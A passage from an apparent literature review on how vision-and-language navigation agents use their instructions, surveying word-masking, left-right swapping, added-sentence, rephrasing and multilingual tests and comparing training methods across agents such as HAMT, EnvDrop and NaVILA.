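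Direction words mattered most on RxR, whose routes are deliberately not the shortest. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent needs directions more when it can't head straight for the goal. Hiding the direction words lowered CLIP-ViL's score by 25 points more than the control did, compared with 12 points more for EnvDrop. The two agents have the same design apart from their image features, so this supports the explanation, although the RxR instructions are also almost four times as long.

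The training method can't explain the differences between agents, because EnvDrop (Tan and colleagues), VLN BERT (Hong and colleagues) and HAMT all learned from a mixture of imitation and rewards. VLN BERT may have coped better with hidden words than EnvDrop because its pretraining included guessing masked words, which EnvDrop never practised.

Zhu and colleagues also painted over every object in the pictures that the instruction mentioned. Success fell by 5 to 24%, only 2 to 5 points more than when they painted over random objects. Hiding the nouns in the text reduced the same agents' success more, by 20 to 48%. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubt that the agents reliably match words to objects. However, the agents may have recognised places from what was still visible, such as the rest of a music room when the piano was painted over.

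Hiding words only at test time can exaggerate how much an agent needs them. Zhu and colleagues found that one agent for outdoor navigation lost 90% of its success without direction words. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) hid them during training as well, and its agent still did well, probably because the agent had learnt to work out the turns from the rest of the text.

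### Swapping left and right

An agent can guess when a word is missing from its instruction, but a wrong word should send it the wrong way. In *Which way is 'right'?*, Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023) swapped "left" and "right" in the R2R test instructions and compared two kinds of agent. One is the VLN BERT of Hong and colleagues, which chooses one move at a time. The others, a separate network named VLN-BERT and its successor AirBert, rank complete routes. A search first produces up to 30 candidates, and the network picks the one that best matches the instruction.

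| Test instruction | Ranker VLN-BERT | Ranker AirBert | Step-by-step agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55.90% | 66.45% | 62.75% |
| Nouns hidden | 43.68% | 49.94% | 43.93% |
| "Left" and "right" hidden | 55.56% | 65.82% | 54.66% |
| "Left" and "right" swapped | 56.07% | 66.03% | 46.70% |

The swap made no difference to the rankers. They can succeed by finding the route that passes the named objects, which is easy when they are given the whole route. The step-by-step agent lost 16 points, twice as many as when the two words were missing, so it acts on them. It still succeeded in nearly half the episodes with every turn in the instructions reversed. An average R2R instruction contains only about two of these words, and many viewpoints may have only one sensible way forward.

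The rankers learn to pick the right route from a list and never make their own moves, while the step-by-step agent learned from demonstrations and rewards. Because they differ in both how they choose and how they were trained, the comparison can't show which difference matters.

Hahn and colleagues changed only the training of the ranker VLN-BERT. They added wrong routes with the images in shuffled order, and ten extra rounds in which the network had to guess every hidden spatial word. Success rose from 55.9% to 60.6%, and swapping left and right now lowered it by 3.2 points. Adding 6,000 generated instructions full of distances and turns, with hardly any objects, had no such effect. Changing what the network had to predict in training therefore changed how much it used the words, but only slightly.

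### One added sentence

Success rates make it hard to tell how much a single phrase matters, because errors accumulate over a walk. Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, therefore tested single decisions:

1. The program takes a route from RxR, whose annotations record which words belong to which viewpoint.
2. It cuts the route short at some viewpoint and keeps only the words that lead there.
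3. It adds a short sentence, such as "Turn right and walk forward".
4. It moves the agent along the shortened route whatever the agent predicts, as in teacher forcing.
5. At the last viewpoint, it records the agent's probability for each move, with and without the added sentence.

For turns, objects and rooms, the program keeps only viewpoints where the agent can do what the sentence says but could also go elsewhere. The main agent tested was HAMT, which was trained in several stages, the last combining imitation and reinforcement learning.

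HAMT responded strongly to instructions to stop or turn. It stopped with a probability of 0.72 when told that it had arrived, and 0.65 when the instruction ended there. Telling it to turn raised the probability of moving that way by 0.38 for left and 0.44 for right. It always kept some probability of moving forward, which the training routes mostly require.

Naming an object had much less effect. A sentence such as "Walk towards the chair" raised the agent's probability of moving within 15 degrees of the object by only 0.07. The agent's errors looked much like those of a simple rule biased towards going straight on. Naming a neighbouring room brought the agent 0.26 m closer to it on average, and naming a room several moves away had almost no effect.

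Yang and colleagues also compared HAMT with two versions of EnvDrop. Each score is the average probability, in percent, that the agent assigned to the correct moves.

| Agent | Stop | Turn | Object | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvDrop | 62.7 | 27.1 | 11.1 | 23.6 |
| EnvDrop with CLIP features | 66.8 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 26.8 |
| HAMT | 71.7 | 43.7 | 12.0 | 26.6 |

The large difference is in turning. Yang and colleagues suspect it comes from HAMT's extra pretraining tasks, which include predicting the direction of the next move and the relative position of two views. The broad training method probably isn't the reason, because Tan and colleagues' original EnvDrop also combined imitation with rewards. But nobody has tested the pretraining explanation by training HAMT without those tasks.

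The agents responded weakly to objects, yet Zhu and colleagues found large drops in performance when they hid nouns. Both results can be true if nouns mainly help an agent to track its progress through the instruction or to recognise the end of the walk. The added sentences may also be ambiguous, since a room can contain several chairs. Because the program always led the agent to the test viewpoint along the correct route, these scores don't show how the agent uses words once it is lost.

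### Agents built on large vision-language models

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on four recent agents: CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. They placed each agent at points on the reference route, deleted one, three or five words at a time, and measured how much its next few moves changed. People had marked the part of the instruction that mattered at each point.

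The most influential word was in the marked part 51% of the time for CorrectNav and 34% for NaVILA. Makowski and colleagues don't give a chance level for these figures. Among the 15 most influential words, roughly half an instruction, the shares were 38% and 29%, so chance is probably not far below 30%. If so, NaVILA's most influential word was hardly more likely to be in the marked part than a random word. In 48% of AwareVLN's samples, no deletion changed the agent's moves, perhaps because it could infer the missing words from those around them.

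They also replaced words with their antonyms, working from the beginning of the instruction to the end. The later moves of CorrectNav and DualVLN stayed the same until the replacements reached the later words, as one would expect of agents that use each part of the instruction when they get to it. NaVILA reacted mainly at the start of the walk, which suggests that it later relied mostly on what it saw. Yet Makowski and colleagues found no clear link between sensitivity to the input and success.

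CorrectNav learned from corrections of its own mistakes, and DualVLN learned by imitation without rewards. The corrections may not explain CorrectNav's better focus on the relevant words, because the four agents also differ in their networks, cameras, memories and ways of producing moves.

In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) measured success instead. They tested two video-based models, NaVid and Uni-NaVid, and ETPNav, which builds a map and has a smaller language network. Hiding half the words in RxR instructions lowered success by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. Hiding all of them left each agent navigating almost at random.

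The agents also depended on writing style. When a language model rewrote the instructions in a formal or professional tone, success fell by 22 to 26% for NaVid, 31 to 36% for Uni-NaVid and 37 to 40% for ETPNav, more than when half the words were hidden. Some of these losses may come from mistakes in the rewriting. Jiang and colleagues attribute ETPNav's larger losses to the narrow range of instructions it trained on, and the large models' smaller losses to their broader pretraining.

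Jiang and colleagues' tests in other languages also show how an agent does without usable instructions. Uni-NaVid, which trained mostly on English, succeeded in 59% of episodes with American English instructions but only 12% with Hindi and 11% with Telugu. ETPNav, which trained on all of these languages, succeeded in 54 to 60% of episodes in each. Uni-NaVid therefore needs to understand the instruction to reach the goal, but the results don't show whether it uses the words to choose its route, because they measured only success and SPL.

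### When only the training differs

No study described here trained the same network once by imitation alone and once with rewards, then changed the instructions for both versions. The closest are Thomason and colleagues' comparison of teacher forcing and student forcing, and Jain and colleagues' experiment with shortened instructions, which compared two rewards. There is no such comparison of training methods for the large models.

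*CAST* (2025) compares two models that turn images and instructions into robot movements and differ only in their training labels. One trained on recorded movements, with instructions written afterwards to describe them. The other also trained on counterfactual labels, which pair a scene with different instructions and the movements those would require. The first model navigated competently but largely ignored the language. It could follow "move between the rows of chairs" because avoiding the chairs was enough, but it often failed when it had to find a particular object. The model with counterfactual labels followed complex instructions much better.

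The likely reason is that, with any imitation loss, if a scene always appears in training with the same movement, the model can predict that movement from the images, and reading the instruction doesn't lower the loss. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports the same tendency in robot arms, which often carry out a familiar task when the instruction asks for another. R2R is less prone to this because a typical viewpoint in the training buildings lies on about four different routes, but all instructions for the same route still have the same labels.

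Ordinary R2R training also never includes wrong instructions. *VLN-NF* (2026) tests agents on instructions that name an object missing from the place described, where the right answer is to report that it isn't there. Agents may instead settle for a similar object or keep searching indefinitely. Neither a shortest-path label nor a goal reward would teach them to report a missing object, because both require a goal that exists.
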